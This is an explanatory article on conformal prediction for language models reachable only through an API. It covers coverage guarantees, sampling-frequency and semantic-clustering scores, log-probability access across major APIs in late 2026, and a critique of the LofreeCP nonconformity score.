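# Logit-free conformal prediction for language models available only through an API

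## How conformal prediction works and what repeated sampling reveals

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set is just large enough to contain a correct answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90% of the time. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s and early 2000s (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). It works even when the underlying model is poor, and the user doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

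A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual conformal methods for language models use those probabilities. But many commercial models are closed, so users can send questions and receive text through an API (an interface between programs) but can't see the weights or logits. They can still ask the same question repeatedly, and logit-free methods use only the text of those repeated answers.

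Suppose someone asks a closed model ten times, "In which town did the mathematician Emmy Noether die?" Five replies read "Bryn Mawr", two "Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania", two "Princeton" and one "Göttingen". (Noether did die in Bryn Mawr, in 1935; the replies are invented.) The user doesn't know the answer and wants a short list that probably contains it. Two replies out of ten is weak support for "Princeton", but whether it belongs on the list depends on how often this model's answers are correct when they appear in two of ten replies. Testing the model on questions with known answers gives an estimate of that rate.

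### From scores to a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a short recipe for split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method. The user first chooses a nonconformity score, which is higher the less plausible an answer looks for its question. With repeated samples, an obvious choice is 1 minus the share of samples that gave the answer. If both wordings of "Bryn Mawr" count as one answer, it scores 0.3, "Princeton" scores 0.8 and "Göttingen" scores 0.9.

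Next, the user assembles a calibration set of n questions whose correct answers are known. The user asks the model each question ten times, as with the Noether question, and records only the score of the correct answer. The resulting n scores show how implausible correct answers tend to look under this scoring method.

The user sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold, q̂, to the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate, the share of misses the user will accept. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer that scores q̂ or less.

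Take 19 calibration questions whose correct answers have these scores, in order:

0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9

For an error rate of 10% the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.8. "Princeton" scores exactly 0.8 and gets in. "Göttingen" stays out. Other error rates give other sets:

| Error rate α | Rank | Threshold q̂ | Prediction set |
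|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.7 | Bryn Mawr |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.8 | Bryn Mawr, Princeton |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.9 | Bryn Mawr, Princeton, Göttingen |
| 0.04 | 20 | infinite | every possible answer |

In the last row, the rule requires the 20th score, but there are only 19, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the set excludes nothing. A finite threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), which means at least 19 calibration questions for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

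### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains a correct answer. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any model and any score, and the proof is little more than a counting argument.

Let S be the score of the correct answer to the new question. The user can't compute S without knowing that answer, but the prediction set contains it exactly when S ≤ q̂. The set's coverage is therefore the probability that S is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

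We assume for now that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, nothing distinguishes it from them, so S is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. S is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are smaller than S, which means S is in one of the first k places. This has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the probability is at least 1 − α. In the example it is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

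Ties can only raise coverage. If equal scores are placed in random order, S still has a probability of k/(n + 1) of landing in the first k places, where it is no larger than q̂. S may also land further back and still equal q̂, which also counts as covered. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that S ties with some calibration score. With ten samples per question, the score can take only eleven values, so that last probability is close to 1 and the upper bound is almost uninformative. A user who asks for 90% coverage may therefore get 95%, with longer sets as a result.

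The claim that S is "equally likely to stand at any place" assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test questions would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite list, even though those aren't independent. A user who calibrates on pub-quiz trivia and then asks about drug interactions has no guarantee. Random variation in the model's replies does not by itself violate exchangeability, as long as the user samples every question with the same instructions, settings and number of samples.

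Reusing the calibration set to choose the score breaks the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which a user compares two models on the calibration data, keeps the more accurate one and then calibrates it on the same data. The guarantee no longer holds because the calibration scores influenced the choice of model and the new score did not. Split conformal prediction gets its name from using one part of the data to build the score and another to set the threshold.

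### Ninety percent of what?

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%. The prediction sets always cover the truth for A and never for B, so overall coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose forecasts hold for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. For a language model, the uncovered group might be questions about small towns or questions in Welsh.

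A worried user would want 90% coverage for each particular question, which is called conditional coverage. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate results by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman for the prediction of numbers. Any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur with positive probability. This is because some input could have an unusual answer and be so rare that the calibration data would almost certainly not include it, so a method that guarantees coverage even there has to allow for every answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such a method is no more informative than flipping a weighted coin to return all possible answers with probability 1 − α and none otherwise. Free-text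 questions seldom repeat word for word, so the difficulty largely applies to language models too.

There is some middle ground, but it is limited. A user could ask for 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% achieves this, since even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would amount to at most 5% of it. However, the prediction sets become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method does better when the subgroups can be arbitrary. If the user instead names a few groups beforehand, such as medical and legal questions, a separate threshold for each group gives the full guarantee within it, provided each group has enough calibration questions of its own.

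The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, and coverage varies more when the sets are small. Each calibration set produces a threshold with its own long-run coverage. If the n calibration questions are independent and there are no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. With 19 questions and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 questions, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

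### What a bad score costs

The coverage proof holds even if the score is uninformative. Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 1 for each answer. The threshold for 90% coverage is then near 0.9, so each option of a four-way multiple-choice question enters the set with probability 0.9, and the average set holds 3.6 of the four options. These sets have the required coverage but are useless. Coverage alone is therefore a poor way to compare two conformal methods, since any correct implementation reaches it on exchangeable data. Set size is a better comparison because a good score produces smaller sets.

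The proof used only the order of the scores, so applying any function that keeps the order changes the threshold to match and leaves the same answers in the prediction set. This is useful for closed models, whose probabilities are hidden. The natural substitute for a hidden probability is the answer frequency, the share of the samples for a question that give the same answer. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 samples of a single question. By the same formula, 30 samples leave a margin of about 18 points either way. But a conformal score only has to put answers in roughly the right order, and Su and colleagues suggest that about 30 samples per question are enough for that.

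A test of whether sampling frequency tracks a model's probabilities used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with 20 samples each from Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model whose open weights make the true probabilities available for comparison. More frequent answers had higher probabilities on average, but the averages don't rule out many misordered pairs. The test also didn't measure whether frequent answers were correct, and a model can repeat the same false answer in every sample. Conformal prediction compensates for such errors only by producing larger sets, because correct answers in the calibration set get high scores, which raise the threshold.

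Frequency also produces many ties. In an illustration by Su and colleagues with ten samples per question, "Big Bill Broonzy" and "Joan Rivers", answers to two different questions, both score 0.6. Two answers to the same question, "Bill Boonzy" and "Sir William Rockington", both score 0.7. A threshold has to admit or reject tied answers together, even when one looks much better than the other.

### When two answers count as the same

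The illustration lists "Bill Boonzy" and "Big Bill Broonzy" as separate answers, although the first looks very much like a misspelling of the second, a blues singer's name. An answer's frequency therefore depends on the rule for deciding which samples agree.

The simplest rule is exact matching, in which the user trims each reply to a bare answer and compares the strings. Su and colleagues cut the text at the first line break, comma or period, which would shorten "Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania" to "Bryn Mawr" and count the two as the same answer. "The town of Bryn Mawr" would still count as a different answer. Because of this cutting rule, they also had to leave out questions whose reference answers contain a comma or a period. Exact matching suits names, dates and multiple-choice letters. It fails for whole sentences, because if a model gives the same explanation in ten wordings, each wording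 counts as a separate answer with a frequency of 0.1.

The alternative is to group samples into semantic clusters, sets of answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way to do this with two-way entailment. A smaller language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, puts two answers in the same cluster only if each follows from the other. The frequency of an answer is then the frequency of its cluster. In the Noether example, Bryn Mawr has a frequency of 0.7, which strict string matching would split into 0.5 and 0.2. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also measured uncertainty over meanings, to detect what it calls confabulations, outputs that are both arbitrary and wrong. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*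 (2025), one variant of this measure uses only cluster frequencies, so it also works on a closed model.

The grouping is decent but has visible errors. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, a check against 300 hand-labelled outputs found the entailment classifier right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Longer answers seem to be harder. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated, which the two-way test keeps apart because they present the facts in a different order. It proposes replacing the test with cosine similarity, a graded measure of how close two texts are once they have been converted to vectors. This avoids a yes-or-no decision on each pair, but forming clusters, and therefore calculating frequencies, still requires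 a cut-off. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters with a human rater's. A language-model judge, an entailment classifier and a method based on text vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 means identical groupings.

Mistakes in grouping don't break the conformal guarantee if the user applies the same rule to calibration and test questions, but they do change what the guarantee means. A rule that splits one meaning into several clusters lowers the frequency of correct answers, which raises the threshold and lengthens the sets. Merging a wrong answer with a right one is arguably worse, because the set then counts as covering the truth even when the text the user reads is false, and coverage computed with the same rule won't show the error.

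### The arithmetic of rare answers

The user can measure how often an answer appears in the samples, but some possible answers may not appear at all. If the model gives an answer with probability p on each independent draw, all m samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^m.

| Probability of the answer, p | All 10 samples miss it | All 30 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
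| 0.20 | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 55% | 149 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 74% | 299 |

An answer with a probability of 2% is more likely than not to be missing from 30 samples. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes 149 samples (the rule of thumb is about 3/p for an answer with probability p), and the user has to pay for that many on every question. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) shows in general that the returns from further sampling also diminish. In this example, the first draw has a 2% chance of finding the answer, but the 31st has only a 1.1% chance of being the first to find it, because an earlier draw may already have done so.

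Frequency is also a crude score for answers that appear only once or twice. In 30 samples, an answer with probability p = 0.02 appears exactly once about 33% of the time, and an answer with p = 0.05 does so about 34% of the time. A single appearance is therefore almost no help in telling the two apart, although one is two and a half times as probable as the other. Both get a frequency of 1/30, as does any error that comes up once. Frequency is a good score for answers seen often. If one answer appears 20 times and another 5, the order is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. A method designed to produce short sets needs other evidence to separate candidates tied at one or two appearances.

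An answer that never appears in the samples can't be scored or put in the prediction set. Su and colleagues give the correct answer an infinite score when it is missing from a calibration question's samples. If this happens for much more than a share α of the calibration questions, the threshold becomes infinite, and no set made only of sampled answers can reach the target coverage. Noorani and colleagues add an "everything else" label to the set when needed, which stands for all the answers that sampling didn't produce. They decide when to add it by estimating the missing mass, the total probability of those unseen answers.

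## Methods that need token probabilities and why they fail on closed models

Token probabilities would fix both weaknesses of repeated sampling, which are coarse frequencies and possible answers that never appear in the samples. When the answer is a single token, one run of the model gives a probability for every possible answer, and ties are rare. Two methods from 2023 rely on these probabilities, so a user of a closed model would have to replace a step in each.

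### Reading the probabilities of four letters

*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2023) applies split conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model. The questions come from 16 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the next token should be A, B, C or D.

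The method converts the logits of those four tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four. Logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability, so the scores are 0.36, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.97, and a threshold of 0.92 would keep the first three options. To reduce noise, Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example.

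Only reading the logits requires access to the model's internals. The calibration set, the threshold and the rule for building the prediction set work with any score, so a user could ask the question 30 times and score each letter by how often the model picks it. Su and colleagues do something similar for free-text answers with LofreeCP, whose score is based largely on answer frequency. With multiple-choice questions, the user also knows all four options in advance, so a letter that never appears in the samples can still get the worst possible score and enter the prediction set if the threshold is high enough.

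Kumar and colleagues used half of each subject's questions for calibration and half for testing, repeating this over 100 random splits. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets averaged 2.4 options in marketing, 3.6 in college chemistry and machine learning, and 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would give about 3.6, so the logits apparently didn't help in the last three subjects. LLaMA-13B is weak by current standards, and a more accurate model would give smaller sets.

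In the same experiment, a threshold calibrated on high school computer science covered only about 83% of business ethics questions, which are not exchangeable with the calibration questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the MMLU setup with a single threshold for all subjects, which guarantees coverage only on average across them.

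### Sampling until the set is good enough

Open-ended questions come without a list of options. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the prediction set while they sample. For each question, the method repeats four steps, up to a sampling budget of 20:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its likelihood is below a first threshold. The likelihood is the product of the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length.
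3. Discard it if its wording overlaps with an answer already in the set by more than a second threshold.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold.

Step 2 needs token probabilities, and so does step 4 in the two main versions of the method, which use either the highest likelihood in the set or the sum of the likelihoods as the confidence score.

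The user can't set three thresholds by sorting the calibration scores and picking one, so Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test, which treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test. They run the combination on the calibration questions and count the misses, meaning questions whose set contains no admissible answer (one that the matching rule accepts as correct). Then they calculate how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were α. With 100 questions and a true miss rate of 10%, the probability of four or fewer misses is 2.4%, and the probability of five or fewer is 5.8%. At the 5% level, a combination therefore passes only if it has at most four misses.

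Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to rank the combinations from most to least promising. They then test the combinations in that order on the remaining data and stop at the first failure. Among those that pass, they choose the one that best balances small sets and few unnecessary samples.

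With 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting long-run coverage is at least 1 − α. This is stronger than the guarantee of split conformal prediction, which holds only on average over calibration sets. It requires a stricter test, since split conformal prediction would set its threshold so that about nine of 100 calibration questions were misses. The questions must also be independent draws from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

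None of this depends on where the scores come from, provided the user fixes the scoring functions before calibration. Quach and colleagues include a version that only counts samples, without filtering them. If every draw had a 30% chance of being admissible, seven draws would be enough for 90% coverage, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. In practice the chance of an admissible draw is unknown and varies between questions, but the counting version draws the same number of answers for every question.

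On TriviaQA, with answers from LLaMA-13B, the two likelihood-based versions produced sets less than half the size of the counting version's, averaged over the range of error rates. The gap seems to come mainly from duplicates, which the counting version keeps and which are common among short trivia answers. Another version, which counts samples but removes near-duplicates, produced sets about as small as those of the likelihood-based versions, though it drew more unnecessary samples. (Quach and colleagues describe this version as using only duplicate removal, but they also list it among the methods with logit access.) Likelihood therefore seems to have helped mainly with deciding when to stop sampling. On the longer texts (news summaries and chest X-ray reports), even plain counting gave competitive set sizes.

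The abstract of *Conformal Language Modeling* presents the method as suitable for any API that supports sampling, while the introduction assumes that the user also has the likelihoods. Each statement is correct for a different version of the method. The counting version works with a closed model but has a poor stopping rule. Noorani and colleagues address that weakness with CPQ, which estimates the probability of answers not yet seen to decide when to stop.

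### What the main APIs return in late 2026

APIs that reveal token probabilities return them as logarithms, usually for the sampled token and a few of the most likely alternatives. Token probabilities are least available for reasoning models, which write intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before they answer.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, users of that model can request log probabilities or set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, only when reasoning is switched off. *Using GPT-6* keeps both restrictions. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so users of those two models can't get token probabilities or choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms the limits for Astra without giving a reason. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, 2026, doesn't mention either feature.

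| Model or service | Token probabilities | Top tokens | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes, documented for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 | Yes |
| Claude | No parameter listed | None | Yes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Google is more open, at least on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request log probabilities, but its example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't establish that the newer Gemini 4 models return them. The reference documentation for LangChain, a software library for building on language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 top tokens. Google Cloud also lists temperature as a request setting. However, a developer reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs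 support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that the newer Interactions API lacks the log-probability fields.

The evidence on Anthropic is less direct. *API Coverage*, a third-party list of the parameters in Anthropic's main API, includes temperature but no parameter for log probabilities. Anthropic's *Release notes* refer to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, which implies that the model accepts them.

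Documented access can also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the sampled token's probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more top tokens. A later post reports that requests for 20 top tokens then worked on GPT-5.4. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty probability fields when the user forces the reply into a fixed format. This problem would affect any method that forces the model to reply with a single letter and then scores the letters by their probabilities.

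### How much access each score needs

Without token probabilities, a user can't calculate Kumar and colleagues' score or the likelihood in *Conformal Language Modeling*. One workaround is to score the closed model's answers with an open-weight model's probabilities. The guarantee still holds, but the sets will be small only if the open model is good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Partial access is enough to compute the likelihood of a sampled answer if the API returns the sampled token's probability at each step, because the likelihood depends only on the tokens the model produced. Kumar and colleagues' method also needs the probabilities of letters the model did not choose, and a short list of top tokens may omit some of them.

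Suppose the API returns five tokens: "A" with probability 0.70, "B" with 0.20, "C" with 0.06, "The" with 0.02 and "Option" with 0.01. The softmax over the four answer letters equals each letter's probability divided by the total for all four, so the user can recover it almost exactly. "D" is missing, so its probability is at most 0.01 and its nonconformity score is at least 0.989. With a threshold of 0.95, "D" is excluded from the prediction set whatever its true probability, but with a threshold of 0.995, the user can't tell whether it should be included.

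A simple fix is to give every missing letter the smallest probability on the list. The guarantee holds if the user does this for both calibration and test questions, but all missing letters in a question then get the same score.

### One answer, many strings and many paths

Even complete token probabilities only give the user the probability of a string, when the user wants the probability of an answer. Suppose a model gives "Bryn Mawr" a probability of 0.35, "Bryn Mawr, Pennsylvania" 0.28 and "Princeton" 0.37. "Princeton" is the most likely string, but the model answers Bryn Mawr 63% of the time. To get that figure from token probabilities, the user would have to find every wording of the answer and add up the probabilities.

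Reasoning models make this harder because the probability of the visible answer depends on the hidden text before it. In the following invented example, the model can take one of two hidden reasoning paths when asked where Emmy Noether died.

| Hidden path | Probability of the path | "Bryn Mawr" after this path | "Princeton" after this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that Noether taught at Bryn Mawr College | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
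| Recalls that Noether lectured in Princeton | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The overall probability of "Bryn Mawr" is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.633, which leaves 0.367 for "Princeton". Suppose the user draws one reply through each path, and the API returns only the probability of the visible answer. It returns 0.90 for "Bryn Mawr" and 0.99 for "Princeton", so their nonconformity scores are 0.10 and 0.01. "Princeton" gets the better score even though it is less probable overall, and a threshold of 0.05 would keep "Princeton", the wrong answer, and drop "Bryn Mawr", the right one.

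A reasoning model's hidden text can run to thousands of tokens, so there are too many possible versions to sum their probabilities. Repeated sampling avoids the sum because each sample generates one version at random and then one answer, so the frequency of an answer estimates its overall probability. Sampling is therefore useful even with full access to the model's token probabilities.

Kumar and colleagues didn't face this problem because they read the logits of the first token after the prompt. Their prompt told the model to reason step by step, but the model had no chance to write out any reasoning before that token.

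### What miscalibration costs

A model is miscalibrated if its probabilities don't match how often it is right. Quach and colleagues cite earlier research which found that logits tended to be overconfident and that alignment training made this worse. Miscalibration is a limited problem for conformal prediction, because only the order of the scores matters. If a model overstates its confidence in the same way on every question, the prediction sets don't change.

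Prediction sets become larger than necessary when the error in a model's probabilities varies between questions. Suppose a model is overconfident about law but not about medicine. It might give false legal answers a probability of 0.9 and correct medical answers 0.7, so any threshold low enough to include the medical answers also includes the false legal ones. Coverage still holds on average over questions.

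In the MMLU experiment, the average gap between LLaMA-13B's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. Yet marketing had the smallest prediction sets, with an average of 2.4 options, compared with 3.2 for biology. Marketing was one of the easier subjects for the model, and in this comparison accuracy affected set size more than calibration did.

### TECP and the meaning of "black-box"

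In *TECP*, Xu and Lu (2025) present their method as "logit-free" and suitable for black-box models that return only generated text. Their initial score fits this description. It combines the share of samples that agree with an answer and the answer's average similarity to the other samples. They then replace this score with token entropy to avoid the computation that clustering requires.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Xu and Lu calculate −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary at each position in an answer, then sum the results. This requires the full distribution at every position, which is more access than either method from 2023 needs. A list of the top 20 tokens is not enough to calculate the entropy exactly, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If the tokens outside the list hold 1% of the probability, they add more than three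 times as much entropy when 100,000 tokens share it equally as when one token holds all of it.

Xu and Lu describe the method as "white-box" in their conclusion and limitations, and they tested it only on open-weight models, for which the full distributions are available. Other authors also use the label "black-box" loosely, so the formula for a method's score is a better guide to whether it needs token probabilities. Quach and colleagues call their model "potentially black-box" in the same sentence that assumes access to its likelihoods. Kumar and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for models behind commercial APIs, although their score needs logits.

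TECP's results also give little reason to seek this extra access. With ten samples per question, the average set held about 9 answers at a target error rate α of 0.1, about 8 at 0.2 and about 1 at 0.9, for all six models on both TriviaQA and CoQA. A random score would give the same sizes, since it would admit each sample with probability 1 − α. The pattern could also arise if calibration used all sampled answers instead of only the correct ones, which Xu and Lu allow. In either case, the set sizes are not evidence that low entropy indicates a correct answer. Coverage at the 90% target was mostly between 94% and 100%, but that is easy to reach when the set keeps nine of ten samples and the experiment has already discarded every question with no acceptable sample.

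## LofreeCP: scoring answers by frequency, entropy and similarity

Su and colleagues designed LofreeCP, short for logit-free conformal prediction, to produce small prediction sets without token probabilities. It is ordinary split conformal prediction with a new nonconformity score, which the user computes from a few dozen sampled answers. The score depends mainly on how often each answer appears. Two other terms help to separate answers that appear equally often: the entropy of the samples, which is higher the more they disagree, and each answer's similarity to the most frequent answer.

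### Where 9,604 comes from

The argument for ranking answers, instead of estimating their probabilities, begins with a lemma about the cost of estimation. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the answer's frequency in m independent samples varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). For large m the frequency is roughly normal, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The standard deviation is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√m. Keeping the error within one percentage point even there requires

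1.96 × 0.5/√m ≤ 0.01

so √m must be at least 98, and m at least 9,604.

This number, which Su and colleagues call a minimum, is the minimum only for the worst case. By the same formula, an answer with probability 0.1 takes 3,458 samples, and one with probability 0.02 takes 753. Widening the margin of error to five percentage points reduces the worst case to 385. Hardly anyone would pay for even that many samples on every question, so the practical conclusion still holds.

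Ranking answers takes fewer samples than estimating their probabilities to within one percentage point, because the gap between two probabilities is often much wider than that. If two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, either frequency could easily be 14 points off in 30 samples, yet the more probable answer still appears more often about 97% of the time. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, it appears more often only 68% of the time, and the other 32% are ties or reversals.

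### Why ties make sets longer

Suppose the user draws ten samples per question and finds that 86% of correct answers appear at least twice and 93% at least once. If frequency is the only score, requiring two appearances misses a 90% coverage target, so the threshold has to admit every answer seen even once. This raises coverage to 93% but also adds every wrong answer that appeared only once to the prediction sets. A score that also ranked the one-off answers by quality would admit only some of them and keep coverage near 90%.

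Entropy helps to separate tied answers to different questions, because the model's sampled answers may nearly all agree on one question and vary widely on the other. Similarity separates tied answers to the same question. In Su and colleagues' ten-sample illustration, adding entropy to frequency still leaves ties at two scores, and adding similarity removes those too.

### The three terms

The nonconformity score of an answer is

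N = −F + λ₁H − λ₂SS

and a lower score means a more plausible answer. F is the answer's frequency. The minus sign gives frequent answers low scores, and the order is the same as with 1 − F.

H is the normalized entropy of all the samples for the question:

H = −Σ F log F / log m

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and m is the number of samples. H is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if no two do. H has the same value for every answer to a given question.

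SS, for semantic similarity, is the cosine similarity between an answer and the most frequent answer to the same question. Su and colleagues turn each answer into a vector of 200 numbers with FastText, which builds word vectors partly from sequences of letters within each word. They omit SS for the most frequent answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much entropy and similarity count.

Suppose a weaker model, when asked where Emmy Noether died, gives the answers below in ten samples. Both weights are 0.5, and the invented similarities to "Princeton" are 0.4 for "Philadelphia", 0.9 for "Princeton Junction" and 0.1 for "Bryn Mawr". H is the entropy sum divided by log 10, or 1.089 / 2.303 = 0.473.

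| Answer | Samples | −F | 0.5 × H | −0.5 × SS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 6 | −0.60 | 0.24 | left out | −0.36 |
| Princeton Junction | 1 | −0.10 | 0.24 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Philadelphia | 2 | −0.20 | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Bryn Mawr | 1 | −0.10 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

"Princeton Junction" now ranks ahead of "Philadelphia", although the model gave it half as often. Similarity can therefore change the order of two answers even when their frequencies differ. At this weight, a difference of 0.2 in similarity offsets a difference of one sample in ten.

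The pseudocode in the LofreeCP paper adds the frequency term in both the calibration and test steps, whereas the equation subtracts it. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's illustration also subtracts frequency, so implementations should follow the equation. With a plus sign, "Princeton" would score 0.84, the worst of the four, although it appeared most often. Coverage would still hold, as it does with any score, but the sets would be much larger than necessary.

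In a smaller mismatch, the main text keeps only answers that score below the threshold q̂, while the pseudocode also keeps those that equal it. Here the pseudocode is right, because the coverage proof counts answers that score exactly q̂ as covered.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

The correct answer in the example, "Bryn Mawr", has the worst score of the four. By frequency alone it would tie with "Princeton Junction", but the similarity term makes its score much worse because it is very unlike the model's most frequent answer, which is wrong. A threshold of 0 would give a set of three wrong answers, and any threshold high enough to include "Bryn Mawr" would also include those three.

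Su and colleagues assume that, of two answers seen equally often, the one closer to the most frequent answer is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the most frequent answer is right or nearly right, but if the model repeatedly gives a badly wrong answer, the one closer to it is less likely to be right.

In the LofreeCP paper's TriviaQA results, the most frequent answer from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 open-weight model, was correct for only 66.5% of questions. LofreeCP's answer sets included a correct answer for 80.1% of questions, against a target of 80%. If the sets nearly always contained the most frequent answer, as seems likely at that target, coverage was close to 100% where that answer was right and only about 41% where it was wrong. The overall guarantee still holds, but almost all the misses would then fall on the questions where the user most needed an alternative.

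Even when the most frequent answer is correct, a near-copy may add little to the set. Su and colleagues use exact matching, so if "Big Bill Broonzy" is both the reference and the most frequent answer, adding "Bill Boonzy" neither improves coverage nor informs the reader. Similarity is most useful when the most frequent answer is close to the reference but doesn't match it. If the model generates "Lewis" six times and "Sinclair Lewis" once, and the reference is "Sinclair Lewis", the similarity term makes the only matching answer more likely to enter the set. Some of its benefit may therefore come from compensating for strict matching, and it would probably help less if the user first grouped answers by meaning.

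A high λ₂ can also rank a near-copy above the most frequent answer, because the most frequent answer gets no similarity credit. In the example, "Princeton Junction" overtakes "Princeton" once λ₂ exceeds about 0.56. Su and colleagues try weights of up to 2.

### What entropy does to a set

H is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't change their ranking. It shifts all their scores together relative to the threshold, so if λ₁ is positive, an answer needs more support to enter the set when the samples disagree.

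The entropy term shortens the set when the model is less certain, although a set is supposed to be longer in that case. In the TriviaQA test that compared frequency with probability, Su and colleagues also found that the share of questions for which Llama-2-7b never produced the correct answer rose with entropy. Listing more of the samples can't help on those questions, so a method that aims for small sets on average does better to list fewer answers when entropy is high and more when it is low.

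However, the entropy adjustment is crude because it is the same for every answer to a question. When most samples agree, it also favors the answers that rarely appeared. Suppose the ten samples for one question split seven to three, giving H = 0.27, while for another question one answer appears three times and seven others appear once each, giving H = 0.86. With λ₁ = 0.5 and similarity left aside, the answer that appeared three times scores −0.17 for the first question and 0.13 for the second. Lower scores mean more plausible answers, so the minority answer to the first question is rated above the most frequent answer to the second.

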